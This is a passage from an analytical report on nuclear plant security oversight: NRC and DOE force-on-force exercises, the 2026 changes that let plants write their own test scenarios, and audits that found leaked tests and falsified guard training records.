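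The inspectors give the scenario to the mock adversary team, which writes a detailed plan for the attack. Once the inspectors approve it, the plant prepares a schedule of what the exercise controllers should announce or simulate at each point. Some of the plant's staff therefore know the scenario beforehand and have to keep it from the officers who will defend against it.

The exercise follows two weeks later, a gap that will grow to three weeks in 2027. The mock attackers rehearse in the meantime, and the plant can object to parts of the scenario it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat.

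#### Mock attackers, lasers and controllers

During a force-on-force exercise, the plant has two guard forces. One keeps protecting the site while the other plays the defenders. The plant may not use more armed responders and armed officers in the exercise than its security plans list, so it cannot bring in extra people to win.

The mock attackers come from one of two teams. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, manages one, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage the other. The background paper calls this arrangement independent because the attackers don't work for the plant being tested. But the industry has an interest in plants doing well, so the NRC's inspectors and the military advisers also watch how the attackers prepare.

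Both sides use the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System, or MILES. Their weapons fire blanks and a laser beam, and sensors on the participants register hits. The NRC gets the equipment through an agreement with DOE, which developed the standard for testing and calibrating it. Calibration matters because a badly aligned laser could make a well-aimed shot miss.

Controllers enforce the rules under a lead controller. Their main responsibility is safety, since armed people are moving through an operating nuclear plant. They also announce events that are too dangerous to reproduce, such as an explosion.

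#### Critique and corrective action

After every drill or exercise, participants hold a critique to identify problems in their performance, plans and equipment. If a problem weakens the defense, the plant must enter it in its corrective action program, which tracks problems until they are fixed. After an NRC exercise, the plant also adds temporary protection where necessary while it works on a permanent fix.

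In 2025 the NRC used four labels for the result of an exercise:

- **Effective:** the officers protected the target set by carrying out the site's defense as planned.
- **Marginal:** they saved part of the target set, but the attackers reached some of it first.
- **Ineffective:** the defense failed, and the attackers simulated destroying the whole target set.
- **Indeterminate:** something distorted the exercise so badly that the inspectors couldn't judge the outcome.

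An exercise could be indeterminate even if the officers beat the attackers, for example if they used tactics that weren't in the site's plan or their training. This makes sense because the NRC is testing the plan, and another shift might not improvise as well.

### Artificiality

An artificiality is any feature of an exercise that would not exist in a real attack. The NRC guide describes several that are hard to avoid. Controllers may call a time-out for safety or put the control room off limits. An attacker who pretends to cut through a barrier may have to wait as long as the real task would take. If poor weather or darkness would make an exercise too dangerous, the plant can cover those conditions in a tabletop exercise.

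Some artificial features of an exercise help the defenders, and others help the attackers. A laser can't pass through a bush that would barely slow a bullet, so the bush protects whoever is behind it. A time-out gives both sides time to think.

In a force-on-force exercise, the defenders' biggest advantage is probably knowing roughly when the attack will come. In a real attack, they might be eight hours into a dull night shift after years without an incident. Winning an exercise is therefore good evidence that alert officers can carry out the plan, but weaker evidence of how they would perform on an ordinary night.

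Plants must minimize artificialities in force-on-force exercises, but they can't eliminate them without endangering people. Even so, the NRC calls these exercises the most realistic evaluation of a plant's defense "short of an actual attack".

### Results, and what they can show

The NRC conducted 18 force-on-force inspections in 2025, 17 of them at power plants and one at a Category I fuel facility. It planned two exercises per inspection, but bad weather canceled two and a lapse in government funding canceled one. Of the remaining 33 exercises, 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective.

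The numbers have been low for years:

| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective exercises | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

All eight resulted in green findings, the lowest level of significance. A plant could lose to the mock attackers and face no further action from the NRC once it had corrected the problem.

Plants failed these exercises much more often before 2001. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that 27 of those tested failed to stop the mock attackers. Lyman, a persistent critic of the NRC, directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. He accepts that security has improved significantly since then, but estimates that 5 to 10 percent of plants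 still fail the test each year.

The 2025 results, two losses in 33 exercises (6 percent), fit that range but can't establish the true rate very precisely. If the exercises were independent and equally difficult, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1 to 20 percent.

Year-to-year changes are even less informative. Ineffective exercises have averaged one a year since 2018. If the underlying rate never changed, chance alone would produce none in about 37 percent of years and two or more in about 26 percent. The increase from zero in 2024 to two in 2025 is therefore not good evidence that plants got worse.

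An individual plant's results are weaker still, because it has at most a couple of NRC exercises every three years. Suppose a plant's defense has a fixed chance of losing each exercise:

| Chance of losing one exercise | Chance of at least one loss in two exercises |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 75% |

A plant with a one in five chance of losing each exercise would probably win both of its exercises and look as good as a much stronger plant. Even a plant with a one in two chance of losing each would have a one in four chance of winning both.

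These rates also don't measure the chance that a real attack would succeed. Inspectors look for scenarios that challenge a plant, so a typical exercise may be harder to defend against than an attack by people who know less about the site. But real attackers might be stronger than the design basis threat, and the defenders wouldn't know which week to expect them.

Exercises are more useful for finding specific problems than for estimating a failure rate. If officers can't hear each other in a particular building, one exercise is enough to show it.

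### DOE's exercises and scenario scores

DOE's protective forces also fight mock attackers in their sites' exercises. DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments, which is separate from the contractors that run the sites, conducts its own assessments.

DOE chooses scenarios differently from the NRC. Analysts at each site write a catalog of possible attacks, and a federal security official approves it. The assessment team then picks one from the catalog. This saves the assessors time and gives them scenarios written by people who know the site. But if the analysts have overlooked a weakness, their catalog probably won't include an attack that exploits it.

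DOE also scores the difficulty of scenarios with the Graded Adversary Scenario Scoring Matrix. The score applies to the attack, not to how well the officers respond. A maximum score limits how many advantages a scenario can give the attackers.

In a hypothetical scoring system, insider help counts for three points, a vehicle for three and a second group of attackers for four, and a scenario may total no more than seven. A scenario could then include any two of these elements but not all three. A cap like this can rule out the hardest combinations while still allowing each element to appear in some exercise.

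In 2024 the NRC joined DOE's nuclear weapons agency and the Defense Department in a working group that compared their methods. The group found that the methods were already similar in most respects, but recommended that the NRC adopt a version of DOE's matrix. King's paper, SECY-26-0015, includes this among its changes.

### The 2026 overhaul

The NRC has reduced the number of exercises it runs at each plant. In 2014 it went from three to two and began watching one of the plant's own exercises as well. In May 2024 the Commission approved a further cut to one NRC exercise, along with a closer inspection of one run by the plant. The 2024 changes took effect on January 1, 2026.

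A month later, King asked the Commission to change its approach. The staff wanted two NRC exercises in a single visit and no separate inspection of the plant's own exercise. The Commission refused and kept one NRC exercise and one inspection of the plant's own. It also went well beyond the staff's proposal by deciding that the NRC would only observe exercises after the current three-year cycle. Safford recorded that decision in April.

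| At each plant, every three years | Through 2025 | Staff proposal | Approved for 2026–2028 | Planned after 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises run by the NRC | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Plant-run exercises the NRC observes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Author of the NRC exercise scenario | NRC | Plant or NRC, as the plant chooses | Plant or NRC, as the plant chooses | No NRC exercise |

Some press coverage did not make this distinction clear. The fullest account, Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), correctly reported that plants would take over the exercises but attributed the whole overhaul to the staff's recommendations. It also reported a planned cut in force-on-force inspections from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, but those figures cover the entire security inspection program at each plant.

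The new force-on-force procedure took effect on July 1, according to the NRC's *Baseline Security Inspection Program Revisions* (2026). The NRC now budgets 161 hours a year for the security program, down from 287. Force-on-force inspections account for 60 of those hours, down from 131. Plants must still hold their own quarterly drills and annual exercises.

King intends to extend the changes, where appropriate, to Category I fuel facilities, which the NRC oversees through a separate program.

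#### One exercise or two

The staff had good reasons for wanting a second exercise. A single exercise may end quickly, involve few of the officers or test only one line of attack. If bad weather or a controller's mistake spoils it, the inspectors have to come back. With two exercises, they have another chance during the same visit.

Some in the industry saw the proposal as an increase in oversight because plants had just moved to one NRC exercise. Others preferred having two exercises in one visit to preparing for two separate inspections.

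King estimated that dropping the second exercise would save about 32 inspector-hours, or less than 11 a year over the three-year cycle. That saving is small compared with the drop in the NRC's chance of seeing a plant lose. For a plant that would lose one exercise in five, the chance of a loss in NRC-run exercises falls from 36 percent with two exercises to 20 percent with one.

Inspectors will still observe a second exercise, which the plant runs itself and can conduct without the outside mock attackers or the NRC's laser equipment. The Commission wants this inspection to use fewer people and more technology.

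#### No labels and no finding for a loss

Under the approved changes, the NRC will stop rating exercises "effective" or "ineffective", and losing one will no longer result in a finding by itself. Inspectors can still issue findings for other problems, and the plant must still correct its weaknesses.

The staff argued that time-outs and simulations can distort the result, and that the labels encouraged a "win or lose" mindset. Plants disputed scenarios when they might have put that effort into learning from them. Jeremy Groom, the acting head of the NRC's reactor office, told Nuclear News that without the labels, both sides would focus on what they could gain from the exercise.

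Removing the penalty for losing a force-on-force exercise could make the scenarios harder, because a plant that faces a penalty has a reason to push for an easier scenario and might accept a harder one if the result had no consequences. But the penalty was already mild, and the NRC could already label an exercise "indeterminate" if artificiality or other problems had ruined it. It did not use that label in 2025. Any doubt that artificiality casts on a plant's losses also applies to its wins.

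The staff acknowledged that people might see the change as making plants less accountable for fixing problems. The NRC will also have to redesign its annual report to Congress because it will no longer formally decide who won each exercise, and the public may lose the only regular count of how often guard forces fail. The NRC could have removed the penalty by dropping the finding and still kept the count.

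#### Scenarios written by the plant

A plant can now write the scenario for its NRC exercise. The NRC still selects the target sets, the direction of the attack and the features of the design basis threat to include. The plant works out the details, and the NRC reviews and approves them. NRC staff expected most or all plants to take this option, which would cut the NRC's time on scenarios from about 96 hours to 32.

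The staff took the idea partly from emergency exercises, in which plant employees already write scenarios for simulated accidents. Groom argued that it would make the mock attacks more realistic because plant employees know their buildings better than the NRC does.

Unlike an accident, an attacker looks for weaknesses that the plant's planners missed. A plant's staff may know every door but still share the assumptions behind its defense, so they are less likely than an outsider to think of an attack that breaks those assumptions. The NRC reduces this problem by choosing the target and direction of the attack. Its inspectors can also reject a weak scenario, though they will have less time to spot one.

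Two of the drawbacks King listed concern this change. Scenarios could vary in quality from plant to plant, and the NRC and the plants would need a new way to settle disagreements about them. People might also think that NRC oversight was less direct because plants were helping to design their own tests. King treated this as a problem of perception that clear communication could address, although the plants would in fact have that role.

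#### A cap on difficulty and fewer live tests

The staff told the Commission about two further changes without asking for a vote. One is a maximum difficulty score for scenarios, modeled on DOE's. The industry is developing the scoring method, and the NRC will evaluate it before using it. NEI had planned to submit a method in February, but a notice in the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) for a closed meeting on April 22 still listed the submission as planned.

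King justified the cap by saying that scenarios should be challenging but still reasonable for a private force to defend against. But the design basis threat is already limited to what a private force can reasonably defend against. If a plant must be able to defeat all the features of that threat in combination, a capped exercise would test it against a weaker threat. The staff recognized that people might think exercises no longer tested the full threat.

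A cap on difficulty could still improve the exercises. If inspectors give the attackers every possible advantage in one scenario, they may need more simulations and time-outs, and the result would be harder to interpret. A good scoring method would let the NRC use a wide range of demanding scenarios over time. A low cap would just make the exercises easier, and the public probably won't learn where the NRC sets it.

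The other change ends live testing of certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly. The industry supported this, noting that the tests took a lot of work and often ended without a clear result. The NRC plans to assess these tactics in its other security inspections instead, though it has also cut the hours for those inspections. A careful review on paper may be better than a misleading simulation, but it can't show how officers would react.

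### Exercises run by the plants

The most disputed change would come after the 2026–2028 cycle, when the NRC plans to watch one exercise that the plant conducts. Groom said that the agency would keep some control and would still pick the target. *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), an NRC fact sheet on the April vote, likewise stresses that the agency keeps the authority to review and approve scenarios, but it does not mention the planned move to observation.

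The industry has long wanted plants to run their own tests. Lyman recounts that the NRC shut down its exercise program in the summer of 1998, after the industry objected to the poor results, and revived it when dissenting staff went to the press. NEI then proposed that plants test themselves while the NRC observed. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's exercises, dismissed the plan as "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". The NRC was still on course to adopt it until the September 2001 attacks, and in 2005 Congress made the NRC's evaluations a legal requirement.

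NEI returned to the idea in July 2025, when it asked the NRC to eliminate NRC-led exercises. In September it added that if the NRC refused, it would support scenarios written by plants and approved by the NRC. The Commission has now approved those plant-written scenarios for this cycle and the elimination of NRC-led exercises for the next one.

#### Conflicts of interest

Lyman calls the decision "legally dubious" and points out that the staff never offered the Commission this option. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he compares the future exercises to professional wrestling, because the plant's own managers and staff would run them.

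The law is less clear than that comparison suggests on whether a plant can conduct its own force-on-force exercises. Section 170D requires the NRC to "conduct security evaluations" that include these exercises, but the NRC could argue that it conducts the evaluation even if the plant conducts the exercise. The law also lets the Commission decide which measures against conflicts of interest are "necessary and appropriate".

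The practical objection is stronger. The NRC staff's background paper lists three main protections against conflicts of interest: an independent mock adversary team, standardized laser equipment, and scenarios that the NRC writes with little help from the plant. None of them applies when the NRC observes a plant's own exercise. The Commission has already relaxed the third and, in its decision, anticipated moving away from the other two.

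Even if everyone at the plant is honest, mock attackers who work there may know the defenders, train with them and share their view of what an attack would look like. They may also be reluctant to embarrass their employer. Military advisers and strict approval of scenarios could reduce these problems, but the Commission hasn't said whether it will keep the advisers.

#### What the NRC still has to settle

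Equipment could be another problem. When the NRC considered letting plants use their own laser systems in its exercises, its staff found that the systems differed too much in safety and capability. In January 2018, NEI itself preferred to keep using the NRC's equipment.

The staff must give the Commission a plan for the transition by June 2028, drawing on experience from the current cycle. It must also consult people outside the agency about the effects of giving up the NRC's equipment and mock attackers.

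The Commission told the staff to adjust its oversight promptly if plants' performance declines significantly. This is sensible, but a decline would be hard to detect. Plants already lost so few exercises that a doubling could be mistaken for chance, and the NRC will no longer record these results as losses. If plants also use different attackers, equipment and scenarios, inspectors will struggle to tell whether a plant did well because its officers were good or because its exercise was easy.

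## Shortfalls found in exercises, training and records

Auditors have found weaknesses in nuclear guard forces for decades. In 1990, GAO reported that some DOE security staff could not shoot accurately or properly handcuff, search or arrest an intruder, according to *The Department's Basic Protective Force Training Program* (2004), a report by DOE's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General.

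The failures that auditors have documented since then are of three kinds:

- An exercise is unrealistic if its conditions differ enough from a real attack to change who would probably win.
- Training is undelivered if officers do not get the instruction that their site's plan or DOE's curriculum requires.
- A test or record is compromised if someone leaks the contents, tampers with the equipment or writes down something that did not happen.

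Compromised records are the hardest of these shortfalls to correct. A supervisor can schedule a missed course if the files show that it was skipped, but she has no reason to investigate when they falsely show that everyone attended.

### Unrealistic exercises

From 1991 to September 2001, the NRC tested each power plant with a series of mock attacks under its Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation program. GAO auditors read the reports on all 80 evaluations for *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003).

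The NRC gave plants up to a year's notice, partly so that they could assemble a second team of guards to protect the site during the exercise. Many also used the time to strengthen their defenses. In at least 45 evaluations, the plant had given its defenders extra training or had more guards, barriers or defensive positions than its security plan required. These plants did much better:

| Defense used | Evaluations | Plant lost at least one mock attack |
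|---|---|---|
| Strengthened for the evaluation | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| As in the security plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |

The plants that prepared most may also have been better run, so the preparation may not explain the whole difference. The two groups were probably also less distinct than they appear in the table. Extra guards were mentioned in the written reports of only 11 evaluations, but an NRC official told GAO that plants had used them in 52 of the first 55, with an average of 80 percent more guards than their plans specified. If that is right, at least seven of the 35 defenses that appeared normal also had extra guards.

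After the evaluation, a plant could go back to its usual defenses, because the NRC could enforce only what was in the security plan. A win therefore showed only that the plant could defend itself after months of preparation. DOE also gave its sites long notice, but it required them to keep any improvements they made for an exercise.

The mock attackers were off-duty guards, guards from other plants and managers, and they had no training in how to attack a site. Both sides generally carried rubber guns, and in one exercise the controllers could not tell when people had fired or whether they had hit anyone.

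The NRC's exercises never tested several features of the design basis threat. The official who ran the exercise program told GAO that including them would have made plants lose so often that the program might have ended. This was a serious flaw, because the exercises were meant to test whether plants could stop that threat.

Permanent corrections were also slow. The NRC took an average of 98 days to send a plant its report and then allowed an average of 51 days to make the corrections, nearly five months in total, but plants had to put temporary protection in place for severe problems.

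In a letter to Representative Edward Markey, the NRC (2003) objected that GAO's report misrepresented "the current high level of security" at the plants and ignored substantial improvements. The objection was fair about the plants, which had added guards and barriers after September 2001. But GAO was reviewing the NRC's oversight, and the NRC had suspended both its regular security inspections and its exercise program, so GAO had no permanent new program to examine. The NRC had banned extra guards and barriers in evaluations in November 2000, but ran only eight more evaluations before the suspension.

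#### What had changed by 2006

The NRC started a new exercise program in November 2004. It planned to test each plant every three years instead of about every eight, with laser equipment and mock attackers trained in military tactics. For GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), auditors watched three of the new inspections at two sites. They found that the exercises were much better but still had several problems:

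- The attacks usually began soon after the agreed period opened, so officers could guess when to expect them.
- During a safety check, an employee made gestures that might have shown officers which targets the attackers would choose.
- One site used volunteers with no security background as controllers.
- The exercise ended once officers stopped the attackers, so a plant that won early did not have to show that its inner defenses worked.

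At one of the two sites, attackers got into the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two. Poorly trained controllers and faulty laser equipment made it unclear whether officers had already "killed" the attackers. The company then spent $37 million on security in six months, and after a repeat inspection, the NRC concluded that the site's defense was adequate.

The laser equipment worked better in the repeat inspection and showed that several officers were firing at attackers who were out of range. With rubber guns, a controller might have counted some of those shots as hits. The NRC told the plant to address the problem in training.

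The NRC told its inspectors to watch for leaks and changed its procedure for safety checks. It neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendation to keep making the exercises more realistic. Some problems from before 2001 could return after 2028 if plants use their own mock attackers and equipment.

#### What DOE officers thought of their exercises

In 2005, GAO auditors asked officers about their training at five DOE sites that held weapons-grade material but were not run by the NNSA. They randomly selected 105 officers, about a tenth of the force. Of the 84 who had taken part in a force-on-force exercise at their site, 23 called the exercises realistic, 23 somewhat realistic and 38 not realistic.

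Thirty-three officers said that safety rules made exercises less realistic. The rules kept some of them from running up stairwells, climbing fences or exceeding the speed limit in patrol vehicles. This may have made the exercises harder for the defenders, since officers who have to walk upstairs arrive later than they would in a real attack. These opinions are weaker evidence than direct observation, but some managers agreed that safety rules limited realistic training.

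Sixty of the 84 officers told GAO that they had been in an exercise within the past year, but GAO could not check their answers because DOE did not require sites to record who participated. An internal DOE review in 2004 had found that the average officer took part only once every four to six years. That review mostly covered NNSA sites, so both findings could be right. GAO recommended that DOE track and increase participation, and DOE accepted the recommendation.

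### Training that officers did not receive

DOE moved its basic course for security police officers to a central school in Albuquerque in 1999 because sites had been teaching it differently. In 2001, the Secretary of Energy let sites teach new officers locally again, as long as they followed the standard 320-hour curriculum and changed only the parts that did not apply to their site.

In 2003, the inspector general's staff found that all ten sites teaching the course locally had changed the basic curriculum or the additional one for special response teams. One had cut its core training hours by about 40 percent. Only one site taught new officers to use a shotgun, and at least seven had made training in defensive tactics or other physical skills less intense.

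Some of these changes were reasonable, since a site without shotguns does not need to teach officers to fire them. All ten sites had also dropped rappelling (descending a wall on a rope) from special response team training after a fatal accident in 1995.

Other changes are harder to defend. Several sites used shotguns, for example to breach doors, but did not teach officers to use them in the basic course. One site taught hand-to-hand combat in slow motion or with reduced force. At another, trainees watched instructors handcuff each other but did not practice it. An officer who has only watched handcuffing will probably struggle to handcuff someone who resists.

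Managers said they made the changes because some courses were unsafe or did not apply to their sites. Security officials also told the auditors that injuries could lower a contractor's performance rating and therefore its fee. Because an injury would count against a contractor immediately, while poor training might go unnoticed until an emergency, contractors had a reason to avoid rough training even though DOE had already analyzed the safety of each course.

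Sites did not have to report these changes to headquarters, and the annual training plans that federal officials approved often left them out. DOE's program offices generally agreed to review the changes and issue clearer guidance. The department's Office of Security disagreed that the curriculum needed a new evaluation, because it was already reviewing the course almost continuously.

The audit established that officers' training differed from the standard course, but not that they performed worse. An incident at Sandia National Laboratories in California, one of the ten sites, shows how hard it is to link performance to training. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that Sandia officers had waited for local police to arrest a suspect, and had not restrained or searched the suspect as DOE's procedures for vehicle stops required. Sandia had changed its training on vehicle stops, but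 the inspectors blamed local rules meant to protect the laboratory from lawsuits, so the officers might have done the same after the full course.

#### Oak Ridge: 154 hours on paper

The clearest case of undelivered training comes from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where DOE has several sites, including the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant. After receiving an allegation that an officer was credited with training the officer never received, inspectors compared the training, payroll and site access records of 21 randomly selected officers for fiscal year 2004. They interviewed 45 people who ran, taught or took the training.

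The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Training at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge Reservation* (2005) describes what they found. The year's training plan called for 154 hours of combat refresher training for each member of the special response team. The members in the sample had spent an average of 89 hours in training, but their records credited them with all 154. Some of the largest gaps came from single days:

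| Courses credited in one day | Hours in the training plan | Hours spent in training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13.5 | Less than 4 |
| 12 | 16.5 | About 5 |
| 12 | 24 | 4.5 |

Other officers in the sample also trained for less time than planned, averaging 44 hours instead of 66. But their records generally credited them only with the hours they completed, so a supervisor could have seen the shortfall. To detect the special response team's shortfall, a supervisor would have had to notice that the records appeared to show officers training for 24 hours in one day.

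The contractor, Wackenhut Services, treated the planned hours as a goal and argued that officers had met the requirements if they passed DOE's qualification tests. DOE's local managers agreed that a site should train officers until they reach a standard, regardless of hours. This approach is reasonable because an experienced officer may not need a full session on a familiar weapon.

Training to a standard is a weaker defense of what happened at Oak Ridge. A separate DOE review that year found that some officers there lacked certain tactical skills, and many of the shortened courses were in tactics. It also doesn't explain why Wackenhut reported planned hours to DOE as if officers had completed them. At another major DOE site, officers completed close to 100 percent of their planned training hours, so a full program was possible.

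Long hours made the problem worse. At Y-12, 39 percent of special response team members and 28 percent of other officers worked more than 60 hours a week on average. Ten randomly selected officers told inspectors that they did not always do the fitness exercise the contractor paid them to do on their own time, and all ten blamed overtime. The force's aerobic capacity fell slightly, by 3.3 percent, between 2000 and 2003, though managers pointed out that about 98 percent of officers still passed their fitness tests.

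Management formally accepted the findings but disputed the main issues so strongly that the inspector general described a "fundamental disagreement". In another report on overtime, the DOE Office of Inspector General noted that the NNSA had hired more officers, shortened delays in clearing new ones and begun talks with unions.

#### Late tests and missing skills

GAO's 2005 review of five other DOE sites also found that 26 of the 105 officers whose records it checked had not requalified with their rifles within the required six months. Eleven of the 26 worked at one site, where eight requalified two to five months late. The site said seven of those eight were late because its shooting range had closed after an accidental shot injured an officer. Two other officers were late for medical reasons, and GAO got no explanation for the remaining 17.

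GAO concluded that the forces generally met DOE's requirements. That seems generous, because a quarter of the officers had missed a firearms deadline, although 103 of the 105 had met the fitness standard. Forty-three officers said they had too little firearms training, and 13 of them fired their weapons only when they had to requalify. Forty-two, including 16 special response team members, said they had few chances to practice tactics as a unit.

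GAO also found that DOE's standard courses gave SPO IIs very little tactical training. DOE had added more by 2016.

In its 2006 report, GAO described NRC inspections that found power plant shooting courses with no practice in switching to a backup weapon or shooting under physical stress. In response, the NRC sent every plant more detailed guidance.

### Leaked tests and false records

On June 26, 2003, officers at Y-12 defended the site in four mock attacks. A computer simulation had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site's federal manager became suspicious and asked the inspector general to help investigate.

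The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirmed that two members of the guard force had watched the computer simulations of all four attacks the day before the test and then took part in the defense. They denied that seeing the simulations had affected what they did or told others, but the inspectors concluded that the results were unreliable.

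The simulation could have been wrong, so the officers might have won anyway. But the site ran the test to collect realistic data for its security plan, and if the predictions were right, the false wins could have left two serious weaknesses uncorrected. Each live test cost $50,000 to $85,000, so Y-12 checked only some of its simulations this way, which made each result more important.

#### Allegations going back to the 1980s

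The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former officers and supervisors. Several described cheating in exercises at Oak Ridge since the mid-1980s, under several contractors. They said managers had told defenders which building and wall the attackers would target, replaced weaker officers with better ones and kept extra armed officers ready to join in. Some participants had also tampered with their laser equipment so it would not register hits.

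No documents supported or disproved these accounts, and two employees whom witnesses had accused denied leaking anything. They said officers trained for attacks on the site's weakest points, which were also the most likely targets in an exercise, so a colleague might mistake good preparation for a leak. That could explain how officers knew which building to defend, but it is less convincing for an exercise in 2000 or 2001. Witnesses said managers told officers the exact number of attackers about three weeks before that exercise.

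Some evidence supported other parts of the story. A Wackenhut official had admitted that the site had used extra standby officers in past tests, and one of the accused employees knew of someone who had been caught tampering with the laser equipment years earlier. The inspectors found the testimony compelling, but it does not show how many exercises were affected.

Wackenhut had already changed its rules on standby officers. It began recording where everyone was at a chosen moment and starting exercises from those positions. The inspector general also questioned whether a contractor should help plan a test of its own guards, and recommended stricter separation between planners and defenders. The NNSA agreed with the findings and said it had begun or planned corrective action.

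#### The 2012 knowledge test

The local news site Oak Ridge Today's *No intentional wrongdoing in Y-12 test question distribution, WSI Oak Ridge says* (2012) reports that another test leaked at Y-12 that year. It also reports that on July 28, three protesters broke into the site, spray-painted slogans and splashed human blood on the building that stores its bomb-grade uranium. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) examines the break-in, including failures in the response to alarms.

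DOE's security office then prepared a written knowledge test for the guards, but the questions circulated within the guard contractor beforehand. DOE had to postpone and rewrite the test. DOE's Office of Inspector General investigated again and reported its findings in *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012).

The investigators found no evidence of cheating, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012), but they did not believe the explanation that people had not paid attention to what the material was. The contractor, WSI Oak Ridge, maintained that its employees had meant no harm. The NNSA rejected the inspector general's view that weak oversight of the contractors had contributed to the leak.

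WSI, formerly called Wackenhut, lost its contract at Y-12. Oak Ridge Today reported that DOE's security office started marking test documents more clearly and encrypting emails so that recipients could not forward them. The office also clarified the role of "trusted agents", the people at a site who may see test material in advance.

These changes should make accidental leaks less likely, but they would do less to stop a trusted agent who wanted the guards to pass, because the agent still has to see the material.

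#### False signatures, scores and patrol logs

Some Oak Ridge officers signed attendance sheets for on-the-job training they did not receive. Instructors sometimes asked whether officers needed training on a topic and let those who said no sign without demonstrating the skill. Inspectors also found four forged signatures but could not identify who wrote them. They referred the forgeries to the inspector general's investigators.

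In GAO's 2005 sample, one officer's record listed him as having met the running standard, but more detailed records showed that he had finished too slowly. The site could not explain the difference, which might have been an honest mistake.

GAO has reported similar problems at power plants. Its 2003 report described a security officer who recorded checks of doors and barriers while he was in another part of the plant. He was the only protection at the time for the area he recorded as checked. GAO's 2006 report found that another plant had lowered the passing score on a weapons test without NRC approval, although every officer who had taken the test had met the original, higher score.

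### Are these isolated cases?

Some of these problems were clearly widespread when auditors found them. GAO read the reports on all 80 NRC evaluations, and the inspector general checked all ten DOE sites that taught the basic course locally, so the choice of sites cannot explain how common the problems were.

There is much less evidence that cheating and false records were common. Most of it comes from Oak Ridge, where inspectors went because of complaints or suspicions. Sites investigated for those reasons are likely to be worse than average, and the comparison site in the 2005 inspection had delivered almost all its planned training. The findings from Oak Ridge therefore may not apply to other guard forces.

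Wackenhut's parent company also provided security at about half of the country's nuclear power plants in 2006. That was a good reason to check the company's records elsewhere, but it is not evidence that those records were false.

GAO's 2006 findings on power plants also need careful interpretation. It read 27 NRC inspection reports and found problems in 16, but these included faulty alarms and badly placed vehicle barriers as well as mistakes by guards. Two of the three exercise inspections it watched were at the same plant, which had a second inspection only because the first went badly.

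The findings are also too old to show how often such problems occur now, though they remain examples of what can go wrong. Since the main audits, the NRC has replaced its training rules for power plants, DOE has rewritten its regulation and Y-12 has changed contractors.

Plants and contractors still test their own officers and keep the records, so one underlying cause of the shortfalls remains. False records are therefore possible at any site, although most employers may never falsify anything.

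### What a clean record is worth

A lack of published cases is also weak evidence that guard forces have no problems. Between January 2001 and June 2003, none of the 104 licensed reactors reported a security problem in the regular self-assessments they sent to the NRC, yet NRC inspectors had recorded 72 security violations in 2000 and 2001. The two results do not contradict each other, because the self-assessments covered only certain serious problems.

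The NRC classed all 72 as "non-cited" violations, which did not require a written reply from the plant. They included the false patrol log and a guard who slept on duty for more than half an hour. The NRC still rated that guard's plant on its public website as meeting the agency's security objectives. The agency defended this approach as a way to encourage plants to find and fix their own problems, but GAO pointed out that NRC inspectors, not the plants, had found the problems GAO described.

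False records are especially easy to miss. At Y-12, the federal manager became suspicious only because the officers won when a simulation had predicted they would lose. If it had predicted four wins, the leak might never have been discovered. At Oak Ridge, the special response team's files looked complete until inspectors compared them with payroll and site access records.

Small samples add to the difficulty. Suppose that one officer in 20 has a false training record:

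| Officers checked at random | Chance of finding no false records, if inspectors recognize every one | Chance if they recognize half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 88% |
| 21 | 34% | 59% |
| 105 | 0.5% | 7% |

Inspectors who checked five officers would usually miss the problem, and even those who checked 21, the number used at Oak Ridge, would often miss it.

The same caution applies to the 27 training inspections that the NRC completed at power plants in 2025, none of which produced a finding. If each inspection had a 10 percent chance of producing a finding, there would still be about a 6 percent chance that all 27 produced none. The result is good evidence that inspectors were not finding problems at most plants, but much weaker evidence that training records were accurate, because an inspector who checks only whether a file is complete would miss a convincing false entry.

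Plants can prepare for announced inspections and fix problems beforehand, so a clean result is even weaker evidence of compliance, and a problem that inspectors still find after months of notice is more worrying.

The public cannot tell whether the same sites keep having the same problems. GAO did not name the power plants it visited for its 2006 report, and DOE's 2004 review of its guard forces is classified.

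Little recent information about these shortfalls is public. The NRC does not publish descriptions of its security findings, and none of the detailed audits discussed here covers 2024 to 2026. The audits also do not count NRC enforcement cases over falsified firearms, fitness or drill records. The false patrol log is one example from a power plant, and one cannot reliably estimate from it how common such cases are.

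A better audit would choose officers at random from every site, give little notice, and compare their training records with payroll, site access and shooting range records. The agencies could publish the overall error rate without naming sites or describing their defenses. GAO's 2005 review came closest, selecting officers at random at five sites. One of 105 fitness records wrongly showed a pass, but GAO was checking whether officers met DOE's requirements, not looking for fraud.

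## Fixed requirements versus performance-based standards

Inspectors could measure the training shortfall at Oak Ridge because the site's plan required a set number of hours. If the plan had only required special response team members to be competent, the inspectors would have had to judge whether the training was enough.

A fixed requirement, which regulators call prescriptive, sets a method, amount or interval that every site must follow. A performance-based standard states the result a site must achieve and lets it choose the method, hours and intervals. In June 2026 the NRC proposed replacing many of its fixed training requirements for power plants with performance-based standards.

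### Where real requirements fall

Most requirements for guards fix some things and leave others open:

| Requirement | What the rule fixes | What the site decides |
|---|---|---|
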